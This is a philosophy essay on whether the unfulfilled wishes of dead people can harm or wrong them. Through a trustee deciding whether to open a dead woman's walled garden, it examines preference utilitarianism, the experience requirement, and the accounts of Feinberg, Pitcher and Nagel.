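# Posthumous Preferences and Whether the Wishes of the Dead Bind an AI

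## What posthumous preferences are and why preference utilitarians must decide about them

A posthumous preference is a preference that a living person has about what happens after their own death. Most people have a few. They make wills, tell their families what to do with their bodies and hope their children will get on without them. Chan (2023) notes in *David Boonin, Dead Wrong*, a review of a philosopher's book on harming the dead, that many people hold such preferences strongly. Philosophers have disagreed since at least Aristotle and Epicurus about whether it matters to the dead person when one of these preferences is not fulfilled. But Heathwood (2025), in *Posthumous Harm*, suggests that the first extended treatment in Western philosophy may be a 1974 paper by the American philosopher Joel Feinberg.

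Suppose a woman called Ada spends much of her life making a garden behind a high wall, and does not like having people in it. In her will, she leaves money for its upkeep and instructs that it stay closed to the public for ever. She dies without changing her mind. Some years later, her neighbours ask the trustee whether they may walk there. They would enjoy it and do no damage, and Ada would never know.

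### What it takes to satisfy a preference

A preference is a comparison that belongs to somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the basic form as "Agent A prefers X to Y". The claim that X is better than Y, by contrast, could be true whatever anyone thought. A desire concerns one thing rather than a pair, but writers on the dead mostly ignore this difference, and it does little harm to read Ada's desire for a closed garden as a preference for its being closed over its being open. She is ranking ways the world might be, and a person can also rank ways the world might be after their death.

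In this literature, a preference is satisfied when its object comes about and frustrated when it does not, whether or not anyone notices. This is a logical sense of "satisfied", unlike the ordinary sense, in which a satisfied person feels something. Rønnow-Rasmussen's *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences* adopts the philosopher Richard Brandt's definition of the fulfilment of a desire, which is "for the desired event to occur". The paper's example is a man who wants the rhino to survive. If poachers kill the last rhinos, they frustrate his preference at that moment, even if he never finds out. If he then hears a false report that the rhinos are safe, he may feel very pleased, but his preference is still frustrated.

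Ada's preference fits this pattern, but it is unusual because she asked for the garden to stay closed for ever. Opening the garden at any time would frustrate her preference, yet it can never be finally satisfied.

Rønnow-Rasmussen is unconvinced by the argument that a dead person's preferences can't be satisfied because they no longer exist. On this argument, satisfaction is a relation between a preference and its object, and a relation needs both of its terms to exist. He replies that people plainly form preferences that are meant to outlast their own state of mind. Someone may want to give money to Oxfam in the future, even if by then they have become too selfish to want to. Deathbed wishes are similar, and everyone understands what carrying one out would involve. The reply seems right, but it settles only that the trustee frustrates a preference of Ada's if he unlocks the gate. It doesn't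 settle whether that is bad, or for whom.

While Ada lived, hers was a posthumous preference. Since her death it has also been a past preference, one that nobody holds any longer because its holder has changed or died. Most past preferences are irrelevant to decisions now because they were about times that have also passed. Nobody can now act on a child's wish for an ice cream on some afternoon long ago. The difficult ones are those, like Ada's, about the present or future.

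### Three accounts of what is good for a person

Whether frustrating Ada's preference is bad for her depends partly on what can be bad for anyone. Theories of well-being address this question. They are about what is ultimately good *for* someone, which is narrower than what is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. The usual division of these theories into three kinds comes from Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984).

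According to hedonism, only pleasure and pain are good or bad for a person in themselves. Ada can no longer feel either, so nothing the trustee does now can be bad for her. Heathwood remarks that anyone already suspicious of posthumous harm should count this in hedonism's favour. Some impure forms of the theory give a different result. Fred Feldman, for instance, has described one on which a pleasure is worth more or less depending on whether what the person is pleased about is true. If Ada took pleasure in the thought that her garden would stay closed, opening it could lower the worth of a pleasure she had years before.

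According to desire satisfactionism, getting what you want is good for you and not getting it is bad for you, whether or not you find out. In Heathwood's example, a man called Zed wants to be cremated, but his survivors bury him. On the unrestricted theory, the burial is bad for Zed, and opening the garden is bad for Ada in the same way. Some adherents reject the unrestricted theory, and some proposed restrictions would exclude wishes like hers.

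Objective list theorists believe that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit suggests that the bad things might include being betrayed, slandered and deceived. The theory's implications for the dead depend on what is on the list. If slander is on it, and counts even when the victim never hears it, then a lie told about Ada at her funeral might be bad for her. Heathwood supposes that false belief is on the list and that the actor Christopher Walken dies convinced that Quentin Tarantino will win an Oscar next year. If Tarantino loses, Walken's life turns out to contain one more bad thing. By the same reasoning, if Ada died believing that her garden would stay shut, the trustee could make that belief false by unlocking the gate, which would be bad for her even if she had never cared much about the garden.

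Philosophers don't agree on which theory of well-being is true, and Heathwood doubts that we can settle that question first and then use the theory to decide whether events after death can harm a person. Some desire satisfactionists find posthumous harm so implausible that they have altered their theory to exclude it, so their view about the dead partly determines which theory they accept.

### Dying, later events, and wrongs without harm

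People often confuse three questions about Ada: whether dying harmed her, whether opening her garden afterwards harms her, and whether opening it wrongs her. It is possible to answer yes to any one of them and no to the others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) gives the name "harm thesis" to the claim that death can harm the one who dies, and "posthumous harm thesis" to the claim that events after a death can still harm that person. The usual defence of both starts from a comparison. Take an event $E$ and a person $S$. Add up everything intrinsically good and bad for $S$ over their whole life as it actually went, and call this $IV(S, W_E)$. Do the same for the life $S$ would have had if $E$ had not happened, $IV(S, W_{\sim E})$. The value of the event for that person is the difference:

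$$V(S,E) = IV(S, W_E) - IV(S, W_{\sim E})$$

The encyclopedia's example is Hilda, who dies at 25 after a life worth 250 in units of pleasure minus pain. Had she lived, she would have had 25 more good years worth 250 and then five bad ones worth −50, for a lifetime total of 450. Her death is therefore worth 250 − 450 = −200 to her. Although being dead is not painful, her death is very bad for her because of the life she missed.

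The same formula applies to events after Hilda's death. If only pleasure and pain go into the totals, her life contains as much of each with the event as without it, so the difference is zero. A hedonist can therefore think that death is a terrible harm and that nothing afterwards can add to it. If satisfied and frustrated preferences go into the totals, the difference may well not be zero. According to *Posthumous harms*, a chapter of the book *Annihilation*, many philosophers nonetheless treat the claim that death can harm us and the claim that later events can harm us as either both true or both false. That can't be right as a general rule, because the hedonist's position is coherent.

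The word "harm" causes a smaller difficulty. Feldman suspected that the concept of harm might exclude harm at a time when a person does not exist, though he thought something could still be *bad for* a person at such a time. Heathwood chooses not to dwell on the word. Posthumous harm here means something bad for a person that depends on an event after their death.

To wrong someone is to treat them in a way that gives them, in particular, a moral complaint. The most common way is to harm them wrongfully, but there may be others. Suppose the trustee had promised Ada at her bedside to keep the gate locked. Chan observes that breaking a deathbed promise can naturally be understood as wrong because it breaks a promise, whether or not anyone ends up worse off. One might also appeal to Ada's rights, or to her say over her own property. The philosopher Ernest Partridge took roughly this position,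 accepting that the living can wrong the dead but denying that they can harm them. This position is easy to hold because, as *Contextual Exceptionalism After Death* reports, most people agree that it is wrong to defame the dead or to break a deathbed promise. Far fewer people seem willing to say that these acts also leave the dead worse off.

Some defenders of posthumous harm argue from the popular claim that we have reason not to do certain things to the dead to the unpopular claim that the dead can be harmed. They say that, in at least some cases, the reason is that doing these things would harm the dead person. If a broken promise or a violated right explains the reason equally well, the argument gives no support to posthumous harm. Someone who finds posthumous harm incredible can also argue that if only harm could explain these wrongs, then perhaps there are no such wrongs.

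All of this assumes that Ada no longer exists. If she were watching from heaven, the neighbours' picnics could annoy her as they could a living person, and there would be no special puzzle. Not everyone accepts that assumption. Chan mentions African traditions in which ancestors remain members of the community for as long as the living remember them, and Feldman has argued that people go on existing for a while as corpses. Heathwood assumes that there is no afterlife and that people stop existing when they die, partly for simplicity and partly because this makes the problem as hard as it can be. The same assumption applies to Ada from here on.

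### Why leaving the dead out is also a decision

Utilitarians think that the right act is the one with the best consequences overall, counting everyone impartially. In the eighteenth century, Jeremy Bentham took this to mean the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Pleasure proved hard to measure, and economists turned to preferences instead. As doubts about the older notion of utility grew, some utilitarian philosophers also looked to preferences for a new foundation. The result was preference utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences. Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996) explain in *Value Based on Preferences* that it differs from other kinds of utilitarianism in its view of what is intrinsically valuable.

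They also distinguish two readings of that view. The first places value in the satisfaction of a preference and the second in its object, so that on the second reading, Ada's wanting a closed garden would make the closed garden itself valuable. Rønnow-Rasmussen works with the first reading and thinks that past preferences cause much the same trouble on either.

Preference utilitarianism is easy to confuse with desire satisfactionism, but it is a theory of what the trustee should do, while desire satisfactionism is a theory of what is good for Ada. The two fit together naturally, but preference utilitarianism also requires the trustee to decide how to act. If he is a utilitarian, he cannot say, as Partridge could, that opening the gate makes nothing worse but is still wrong because of a promise. If the promise matters, it must be because it affects something the theory counts.

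So the trustee, if he is a preference utilitarian, must add things up. Let $n$ be the combined strength of the neighbours' preference for walking in the garden and $a$ the strength of Ada's preference that they should not. Let $w$ be the weight that a past preference gets compared with a present one of equal strength. Leaving aside everyone else's preferences, he should keep the gate locked if

$$w \times a > n$$

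and open it if the inequality goes the other way. Setting $w = 1$ treats Ada exactly like a living neighbour. Setting it somewhere between 0 and 1 discounts her.

A trustee cannot avoid taking a view about the dead by counting only the preferences of the living, because that sets $w = 0$ and means opening the gate. He also cannot avoid it by leaving things as the will left them. If he keeps the gate locked however much the neighbours want to come in, he is acting as though Ada's preference outweighed any number of theirs, which is a much stronger claim than that it counts equally.

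He might hope that indirect reasons are enough. People plan better when they can trust others to carry out their wills, which gives a utilitarian some reason, perhaps a good one, to carry out Ada's. But this reason concerns living people, so it counts alongside the neighbours' walks and doesn't change the value of $w$. Rønnow-Rasmussen deliberately sets such considerations aside. He wants the theory to give the value of satisfying a past preference in itself.

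He sorts the possible answers by whether past preferences should *never*, *always* or only *sometimes* be treated on a par with present ones, so that strength alone decides between them. "Never" covers both ignoring past preferences and giving them a different weight. The theory doesn't supply any of these answers by default. If satisfaction has value in the logical sense, Ada's preference seems to count, and a utilitarian who leaves it out has to explain why. One who counts it at full strength has to explain to the neighbours why the preference of a woman who no longer exists can keep them out of a garden.

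Paris faced the same choice on a larger scale. By the late 1700s its cemeteries were overflowing onto the property of the living, and the city moved the bones to what are now the Catacombs, where tourists view them. Chan thinks that the long dead would plausibly have objected and that the living clearly benefited. The city could not avoid choosing, since leaving the cemeteries alone would have burdened the living. Chan complains that Boonin's book offers too little guidance on how to weigh the two sides. His suggestion is to go by the strength of the desires involved, which, taken at face value, sets $w$ at 1.

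## Whether a harm must be experienced

Ada will never find out what happens to her garden after her death, and for many people that settles whether opening it is bad for her. Defenders of posthumous harm usually reply that living people often fail to find things out too, and that this doesn't always protect them. Heathwood calls this reply the argument from unfelt harm and considers it the most important argument on their side. It has two premises:

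1. An event can be bad for someone even if it has no effect on their experience.
2. If an event can be bad for someone without affecting their experience, then an event after someone's death can be bad for them.

It follows that events after a death can be bad for the person who died. The argument is valid, so anyone who denies the conclusion must reject at least one premise.

Rejecting premise 1 means accepting the experience requirement, the claim that an event can be good or bad for someone only if it makes a difference to their experience. An event makes a difference if the person's experience would have been different without it, even if they don't know about the event or mind it. If a thief steals a letter containing a job offer, the person it was meant for may never learn that it existed, but their working life will feel different from the one they would have had, so the requirement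 allows that the theft harmed them. *Primum Non Nocere Mortuis* (Dees 2019), a paper on bioethics and the dead, calls this version the "Wide Experience Requirement", a name it takes from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. This version is more plausible than the proverb that what you don't know can't hurt you, although both sides sometimes treat the two as the same.

### The cases against the requirement

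The comparison between the dead and the unaware goes back at least to Aristotle. In a passage that Heathwood quotes, he reports a common opinion that good and evil exist for a dead man as much as for a living man who is not aware of them, and gives as examples honours, dishonours and the fortunes of one's children. This is evidence that people group the two cases together, but it doesn't justify doing so. In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle rejected as too unfriendly the doctrine that the fortunes of descendants and friends make no difference at all to the dead. But he doubted whether the dead share in any good or evil, and concluded that anything that does reach them must be too weak to make a happy person unhappy.

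The standard example in the modern argument comes from Feinberg's *Harm and Self-Interest* (1977). Feinberg uses a legal notion of harm, on which someone harms a person by invading one of their interests. A person has an interest in something if they have a stake in how it turns out. Suppose someone spreads a libel about Feinberg among people in a remote part of the country, who come to despise him, and he never hears of it. He believes he has an interest in having a good reputation as such, in addition to his interests in avoiding hurt feelings, embarrassment and financial loss. The libel damages his reputation even if it doesn't affect his feelings or finances. As evidence that he has this interest, he points out that he would be very distressed if he found out. If he cared only about his own feelings, the news would give him no reason for distress.

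This shows convincingly that people care about things other than their own experience. Showing that losing one of those things is bad *for them* takes a further step. The man who wants the rhino to survive would be distressed to learn of its extinction, and his distress would also show that he cared about something besides his feelings, yet many people would hesitate to say the extinction harmed him. Feinberg relies on his definition of harm for the further step, and someone attracted to the experience requirement will question that definition.

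The example also has a gap, because a person can be unaware of an event and still feel its effects, as Kultgen (2022) points out in *Posthumous Repugnancy*. Perhaps someone who heard the libel would otherwise have offered Feinberg a job or invited him to stay. Then his life feels different because of the libel, and a defender of the experience requirement can agree that it harmed him. The example supports posthumous harm only if he never feels any effects of the libel, because a person can't feel the effects of events after their death.

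Kultgen fills the gap with a case from Thomas Nagel's paper *Death* (1970). A man's friends betray him, ridicule him behind his back and despise him while treating him politely to his face, and he never suffers as a result. Strictly, the case needs a stronger condition, because the betrayal could change his experience without making him suffer, for example if he missed a pleasant evening. His whole inner life should be exactly as it would have been if his friends had been sincere. Nagel thinks that most of us would still call this a misfortune for the man, and he asks what assumptions about good and evil could lead anyone to deny it.

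Nagel's case draws part of its appeal from the natural thought that discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy because being betrayed is bad. The experience requirement instead implies that the betrayal is bad for the man only if it changes how his life feels, for instance by making him unhappy when he discovers it. Dees, who calls the man Michael, adds that if Michael did find out, he would wish that his friends had really been his friends, not that they had kept up the pretence a little longer, and he would think that his life had been worse than he had supposed.

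A defender of the requirement could reply that we can explain Michael's anger without appealing to harm, because betrayal is wrong whether or not it harms anyone. That seems right about his anger but is less convincing about his regret, which is about how his own life has gone.

In another of Nagel's examples, a brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the condition of a contented infant. We pity the man, although he doesn't mind his condition. The example shows that a misfortune needn't be unpleasant, which counts against the simplest forms of hedonism about harm. But it doesn't count against the experience requirement, because the man's experience would have been very different without the injury.

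The same problem affects some uses of the most famous case, the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine. The machine stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. In Dees's version, Robin attaches Reginald to the machine without his knowledge. He lives out his life believing that he has a brilliant wife, two accomplished children and a Nobel Prize. Dees concludes that Robin has harmed him profoundly, and that the experience requirement must be false because it implies that she hasn't.

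As it stands, the case doesn't refute the wide requirement. Attaching Reginald to the machine makes an enormous difference to his experience, since he would presumably not have won a Nobel Prize otherwise. Under the requirement, a harm must make a difference to experience, but the difference need not be unpleasant. To test it, we need to compare two lives that feel exactly the same, as Heathwood does. Suppose that Reginald really has won the prize and really has the family. One night Robin moves him to the machine in his sleep, and it gives him exactly the experiences he would have had anyway. If the move is bad for him, the experience requirement is false.

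Many people judge that the real life is better for the person who lives it. The matched version also shows how hard it is to compromise with the requirement. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, points out that the requirement is violated even by a mixed view, on which a benefit needs both a pleasure and something real, such as actual fame. On that view, someone who had both and lost the fame without noticing, but kept the pleasure, would be worse off although nothing in their experience had changed.

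### What can be said for it

The positive case for the requirement starts from an intuition. Heathwood quotes the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who asked how something could really benefit a person "if it never 'touches' her, if it never alters the person at all". Bramble shares the intuition, and Heathwood lists Joan Callahan, L. W. Sumner and James Stacey Taylor among others who have accepted the requirement. But Bramble admits that many people say they don't have the intuition. One possible answer to Kagan's question is that false friends affect Michael by making his friendships false, which is a fact about his life even if not about his mind.

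Kagan later developed Nagel's example into the case of a deceived businessman. He distinguished how well a *person* is doing from how well that person's *life* is going, and suggested that a life includes more than the person does. Dees applies this distinction to the experience requirement, which he thinks is obviously true of well-being, understood as how things are for someone from moment to moment, but false of a life as a whole. On his view, Michael's life is not going well even though his well-being is fine.

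This respects both intuitions but doesn't settle the disagreement. Someone who thinks a harm must be experienced can agree that Michael's life is worse as a *life*, as a biography can have a sad ending, and still deny that anything is worse for Michael. A utilitarian who counts only well-being in the narrow sense would then have no reason to care about it.

Christopher Belshaw, one of the critics Dees sets out to answer, has a different account of what it is to affect a person. He thinks a harm must involve the person's intrinsic condition. An intrinsic change is a change in the person, such as losing a leg, rather than in their relation to other things, such as becoming an aunt when a child is born in another city. On his account, an event harms someone if it brings about a bad intrinsic change in them or prevents a good one. Death straightforwardly does this. Slander and betrayal that never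 reach the victim do not, and neither does anything that happens once the person has no intrinsic condition left to change.

Belshaw's account has some advantages over the experience requirement. It explains why a tumour can be bad for someone before they feel anything. It also gives a single account of injury, illness and death, on which the harm of dying doesn't support the case for posthumous harm. But it excludes by definition what Nagel wants to include. He thinks that some goods and evils are "irreducibly relational", meaning that they depend on how a person is related to circumstances that may lie outside them in space or time. Success and failure are plausible examples. Nagel imagines a man who cheerfully wastes his life looking for a way to communicate with asparagus plants. If the plants had been able to answer, the same man with the same thoughts and feelings might have made a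 great discovery. Anyone who thinks this would have been a better life for him already has a reason to reject Belshaw's account, and those who don't will probably not be persuaded by Michael's case either.

Many people think that Michael is worse off, so a defender of the requirement ought to explain why they are mistaken. Partridge, who thinks that the living can wrong the dead without harming them, made the most serious attempt. He suspected that we never quite believe the stipulation that the victim will feel no effects, because we know that lies spread. In support, he noted that the libel seems less harmful the further its audience is from the victim's life, so that slander among colleagues in the next state seems worse than slander among strangers on another continent. He also thought that readers of these stories confuse their own point of view with that of the victim, who doesn't know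 about the libel. And they may be reluctant to call the libel harmless in case this commits them to saying that it isn't wrong.

These suggestions have some force, particularly the last one. But people care more about what their colleagues think of them than about what strangers think, which would also explain why the harm fades with distance. Feinberg's later wording of the example, which Kultgen quotes, specifies a group whose good opinion he covets and cherishes. Partridge's worry about leaks also can't easily explain the matched version of the experience machine, in which the machine guarantees that nothing leaks.

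Dees discusses two attempts to agree that Michael is worse off while keeping some connection with experience. Silverstein argues that the betrayal affects Michael because he *could* discover it. Dees answers, following the philosopher John Martin Fischer, that the betrayal seems no less bad in imagined cases where discovery is impossible. Taylor argues that the betrayal harms Michael because he would have wanted to live differently if he had known. Dees objects that this makes harms much too common, since a school friend who would have gone out with Michael if he had asked would have harmed him by not mentioning it.

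He also objects that Taylor's test does not exclude the dead, which seems to me the more important objection for someone in the trustee's position.

Ada would probably have left the garden to someone else if she had known that her trustee would open the gate, so opening the gate harms her by Taylor's test.

Dees's example of Aunt Amy raises a more practical difficulty for the experience requirement. Amy is dying and doesn't know that her son Don, to whom she devoted much of her life, is a cocaine addict whose employer has fired him for incompetence. Her family might reasonably disagree about whether to tell her. Under the requirement, Don's failures can make her life worse only if she learns of them, so not telling her looks like the easy choice. A defender can say that honesty still gives the family a reason to tell her. But some of them may think she would want to know how her life had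 really gone, and the requirement can't easily account for that thought.

### Turning the argument round

Some defenders of the requirement accept premise 2 but use it to argue for the requirement instead. Bramble argues that if something could benefit or harm a person without affecting their experience, it could do so even after they were dead. He holds that nothing can benefit or harm the dead, and concludes that nothing can benefit or harm a person without affecting their experience. Partridge reasoned similarly. He thought Feinberg had shown that if living people can be harmed by things that don't affect them, so can the dead, and vice versa. He reluctantly concluded that neither can be harmed.

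Whether this begs the question depends on why one rejects posthumous harm. If the reason is that the dead can't feel anything, the argument is circular, because that reason rules out posthumous harm only if harm requires experience, which is what the argument is meant to prove. If the reason is that a dead person no longer exists, the argument isn't circular, but the reason doesn't apply to Michael, who is alive. Someone who rejects posthumous harm for this second reason has no grounds for accepting premise 2, and without premise 2 nothing follows about Michael.

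Bramble thinks that posthumous fame plainly did nothing to make the unhappy lives of artists such as Van Gogh more fortunate. One can judge these cases this way without first accepting the experience requirement, so his argument doesn't beg the question, though he concedes that it isn't decisive.

He also replies to those who appeal to the dead person's non-existence. He says there is still a subject in one sense, namely the person who once existed. If his opponents insist that the subject must be alive at the time, he asks them why, given that they don't think a harm has to affect anyone's experience. His own explanation is that harm works through experience, so death puts people beyond harm by permanently ending their experiences. This is a good challenge, and it would be a strong argument if nobody could explain the importance of existing in any other way. But his opponents may think that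 the importance of existing needs no further explanation. On their view, something can be bad for a person at a time only if that person exists at that time.

Both sides accept premise 2 but draw opposite conclusions from it, so it helps to compare how confident people are in the two claims it connects. If premise 2 is true, no one should be more confident that unfelt events can be bad for the living than that posthumous events can be bad for the dead. Yet many people seem to be. Heathwood's impression is that most people, when asked, deny that events after death can harm them, while many find Michael's case compelling. Anyone who has both reactions has some reason to examine premise 2 more closely.

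### From the living to the dead

One defence of premise 2 compares time with space. Nagel suggests that for certain purposes we can regard time as "just another type of distance", and he concludes that breaking a deathbed promise injures the dead man. Suppose Ada wanted her garden kept closed, but while she was spending a winter in Lisbon, a thousand miles away, her neighbours climbed over the wall and had a picnic there. They left no trace and she never found out, but her preference was still frustrated. If the picnic was also bad for her, it isn't obvious why a picnic after her death, when she is separated from it by years instead of miles, would not be.

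A better objection is that Ada existed during the picnic, though she was in Lisbon, so someone could have pointed to the person for whom it was bad. Nobody could do that during a picnic after her death. The objection that news could have reached her in Lisbon is weaker, because the example stipulates that no news did, and Fischer's reply to Silverstein suggests that the mere possibility of news isn't what matters. The comparison with space supports the logical point that a preference can have an object far away from its holder, but it supports less well the claim that the outcome is bad for the holder, unless existing at an earlier time counts the same as existing in another place.

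Feinberg seems to have thought that ignorance was the main obstacle to the idea that the dead can be harmed. Heathwood reports that Feinberg's 1974 paper observed that the law rarely presumes defamation can injure a dead man's interests, apparently because of the maxim that what a dead man doesn't know can't hurt him. If that maxim were the only obstacle, Michael's case would remove it and premise 2 would be safe. Nagel groups the living with the dead just as readily, listing the man with false friends alongside a man whose executor ignores his will and another whose books the public credits, after his death, to his brother.

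But Michael exists while his friends are laughing at him, whereas Ada no longer exists when the neighbours are in her garden. His case shows that a living person can be harmed without knowing it, but leaves open whether someone who no longer exists can be harmed. So one can consistently reject the experience requirement, agree that the betrayal is bad for Michael, and deny that opening the gate is bad for Ada.

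The philosopher Barbara Baum Levenbook argues against this position in *Welfare and Harm After Death*. She holds that the events affecting a person's welfare may occur outside the span of that person's existence. She presents this as removing one obstacle to posthumous harm, not as a complete case for it. Heathwood describes one of her examples, in which someone sexually abuses a woman in a coma. Levenbook thinks the abuse degrades the woman and is bad for her in itself, and that the same is true when someone abuses a corpse.

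The example is a difficulty for anyone who wants to accept premise 1 and reject premise 2. Suppose the woman never wakes up. As far as experience goes, she is then no different from a dead person. If the abuse is bad for her during the coma but would not be bad for her an hour after her death, the whole difference must be that she still exists during the coma.

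## Who is harmed after death, and when

If opening the gate is bad for Ada, it is presumably bad for her at some time, but it is hard to say when. Ada no longer exists when the trustee opens it, and nothing had gone wrong while she was alive because the gate was still locked. Epicurus argued similarly that death is nothing to us, because while we exist it has not come, and once it has come we no longer exist. Heathwood calls the version of this problem that concerns events after death the problem of the missing subject.

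The problem rests on the existence requirement. McMahan put it as the view that a person can be the subject of a misfortune only if he exists when the misfortune occurs. But suppose a company dumps toxic waste near the house where a boy called Jules will be born two years later. Although Jules doesn't exist when the dumping happens, it can harm him by making him ill later, when he does exist. Heathwood therefore limits the requirement to things that are bad in themselves, as opposed to bad through their effects. On his wording, an event can be intrinsically bad for someone at a time only if they exist at that time. Opening Ada's gate can't have bad effects later in her life, because her life is over, so Jules's case doesn't show that opening it can harm her.

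Anyone who thinks that opening the gate harms Ada has to say when it harms her. After her death there is nobody to harm, and harming her before her death looks like changing the past. Most defenders of posthumous harm choose the time before death. Feinberg chose each answer at different points in his career.

### Feinberg's first answer

In his 1977 paper, Feinberg placed the harm after death and tried to explain who is harmed. He suggested that harm is done first to an interest. When Cain punches Abel on the nose, the blow harms Abel's interest in having an undamaged nose, and derivatively harms Abel as the owner of that interest. After a death, the owner is gone, but Feinberg thought we could still ascribe the harm to him, much as we charge a dead man's debts to his estate.

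Only some interests can outlast their owners. If someone wants to write an excellent book, another author's excellent book would not fulfil that desire. Death permanently defeats such interests, so later events can neither help nor harm them. Feinberg thought that other interests, including those in a political cause, the welfare of one's children and one's reputation, could survive "in a manner of speaking". Ada's interest in her garden seems to be of this kind. If she had wanted it closed only so that she could be alone in it, the interest would have died with her, but her will shows that she wanted more.

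Feinberg rested much of his argument on three versions of a story about a man who devotes thirty years to building an institution. In the first, the institution collapses a month before he dies, but his friends hide the news and he dies contented. In the second, it begins to founder a month after his death and collapses within a year. In the third, conspirators cause the same collapse, breaking solemn promises they made to him while he was alive. Feinberg took it to be fairly uncontroversial that the man in the first version suffers a grievous harm. The second version seems to differ only in that no subject is left to be harmed, but if interests are the true subjects of harm, there still is one. For readers who doubt this, Feinberg turned to the conspirators, who have surely betrayed someone, and it is hard to think who that could be except the dead man. He argued that if the absence of a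 living subject doesn't stop us from saying that they wronged him, it shouldn't stop us from saying that they harmed him.

The question is fair, but a critic can answer it by also doubting that there is a wrong. It also doesn't support the idea that interests are what we harm. Franchitti (2026), in *I Owe It To Her*, reports Partridge's objection that after a death nobody holds the interest any longer, so it is hard to see how promoting or thwarting it could benefit or harm the person who once held it. She adds that people look after the interests of the dead for the sake of the dead. A trustee who keeps the gate locked is presumably doing it for Ada, not for her interest in a closed garden.

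In his book *Harm to Others* (1984), Feinberg withdrew his claim that interests are the true subjects of harm, because it suggested "a bizarre ontological reification", as if each interest were a little person. His new account placed the harm before death. Waluchow (1986) points out in *Feinberg's Theory of “Preposthumous” Harm* that this account drew heavily on a then-unpublished paper by the philosopher George Pitcher.

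### Pitcher and the ante-mortem person

Pitcher's *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984) begins by distinguishing two ways to describe a dead person. We can describe Ada, who has died, as she was when alive (the ante-mortem person, in Pitcher's terms) or as she is now (the post-mortem person). The dead as they are now, he writes, are "so much dust" if they exist at all, and it is hard to see how anyone could wrong dust. But most of what people say about the dead, such as that Ada was a good gardener, describes them as they were when alive.

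As *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead* (Hauskeller, 2017) explains, Pitcher first applies the distinction to wrongs. He thinks it obvious that we can betray or slander the dead, and that when we do, the victim is the ante-mortem person. If the trustee promised Ada that he would keep the gate locked and then opens it, the person he betrays is the woman to whom he made the promise.

Pitcher then gives a rough definition, on which an event or state of affairs harms someone when it is contrary to any of their more important desires or interests. Ott, in *Are There Duties To The Dead?*, calls this definition "false and useless", because it implies that teachers harm students by grading them fairly and that people harm their partners by leaving them. This seems less of a problem for the definition than Ott suggests, since a deserved bad grade may well be bad for a student even though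 the teacher has done nothing wrong. Ott grants Pitcher the definition anyway, because his main complaint is about who suffers the harm and when. Ada's desire for a closed garden was certainly among her more important ones, so opening the gate counts as a harm on this definition.

Pitcher then argues that when an event after someone's death harms them, they suffer the harm while they are alive. Bishop Berkeley, the eighteenth-century philosopher, had a son called William who died at fourteen. Pitcher asks us to suppose that William had a genetic condition that made his early death inevitable. If Berkeley had known, he would have been miserable that his son was going to die young. Pitcher concludes that having a son who was going to die young was already a misfortune for Berkeley, whether or not he knew. If Berkeley had died before William, he would still have spent his last years as the father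 of a boy who was going to die young, so he would still have suffered the misfortune while he was alive. In Pitcher's image, an event can cast a shadow that reaches back "across the chasm even of a person's death".

The example is persuasive, but perhaps partly because William's genetic condition exists during Berkeley's lifetime, and Ada's case has no equivalent. Someone could agree that it is bad for a father to have a son with a fatal disease and still doubt that a later event can be bad for him when nothing in his lifetime made it inevitable. If William had instead been healthy and a runaway cart had killed him a year after his father's death, Pitcher's view would still count Berkeley as harmed, because he would still have had a son who was going to die young. Many people will be less sure of that. Ada's case is closer to this version than to Pitcher's own, because nothing guaranteed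 while she was alive that the trustee would open the gate.

### Causing an event and making a statement true

Pitcher agrees that backward causation is absurd but denies that he needs it. He thinks the worry arises because people picture a harm as "a kind of alteration in one's metaphysical state", like a bruise. If every harm were like that, an event after Ada's death would have to cause a change in her before she died. Pitcher holds instead that opening the gate makes it true that she suffered a harm while she was alive. He explained "makes it true" with an example from May 1983. If someone blew up the world during the term of Ronald Reagan's successor, this would make it true that Reagan was already the penultimate president of the United States in 1983.

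Heathwood gives a more everyday example. Mia announces that the cigarette she is smoking is the last one she will ever smoke. Five years later she smokes another, so the earlier cigarette wasn't her last. Yet the second cigarette has no effect on the first. It would be backward causation if smoking today could make a cigarette burn faster five years ago. Mia only settles whether the description "her last" fits the earlier cigarette, and that description is partly about what happens afterwards.

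Desires about the future can be described this way too. Ada's desire was as strong, and felt the same to her, whatever the trustee eventually does, but whether it was a *frustrated* desire depends on him. Scarre, in *Speaking of the Dead*, calls this relation "backward signification" and notes that it is common within a single life. If Simon studies hard for an exam and then fails it, he was studying in vain all those evenings, although the failure had no effect on his studying at the time.

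Pitcher's view does not require the past to change either. The past would change if it were true on Monday that Ada had lived her life unharmed, but false on Tuesday, after the trustee had opened the gate. Feinberg instead wrote that when a man's cause fails after his death, it becomes apparent to us that the man was "playing a losing game" from the time he first invested in it. On this account, the truth about whether Ada was harmed never changed, and the neighbours and the trustee only learned it later.

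Hauskeller replies that this makes the future inescapable. In 2017, he updated Pitcher's example by supposing that Donald Trump turned out to be the last American president, which would make Barack Obama the penultimate one. Hauskeller denied that it could already be true in 2017 that Obama was the penultimate president, because then no one could succeed Trump. Ott similarly thinks the view requires determinism, at least about human affairs, since otherwise there is no present truth about what will happen to a dead woman's business.

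Both seem to confuse what will happen with what must happen. Joe Biden succeeded Trump in 2021. If statements about the future can be true in advance, then it was true in 2017 that Obama was not the penultimate president. That didn't force anyone to vote for Biden. If events had gone differently, something else would have been true in 2017. Scarre makes the same point about a professor whose reputation a rival ruins after the professor's death. It was true during the professor's life that his project "wasn't going to succeed", but it does not follow that the project was doomed.

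Some philosophers hold that statements about an undecided future are neither true nor false until that future arrives. A defender of Pitcher who agrees must give up "true all along" and say that Ada's desire becomes frustrated only when the gate opens. Heathwood thinks this version may have serious problems but doesn't involve backward causation. Scarre (2013), in *The vulnerability of the dead*, shows why it needn't involve any. Philosophers call a purely relational change, such as becoming an aunt or a widow, a "Cambridge change," and people who no longer exist can undergo such changes too. When the cardinals elected a successor to Pope John Paul II, they moved the long-dead John Paul I one place further from the end of the list of popes.

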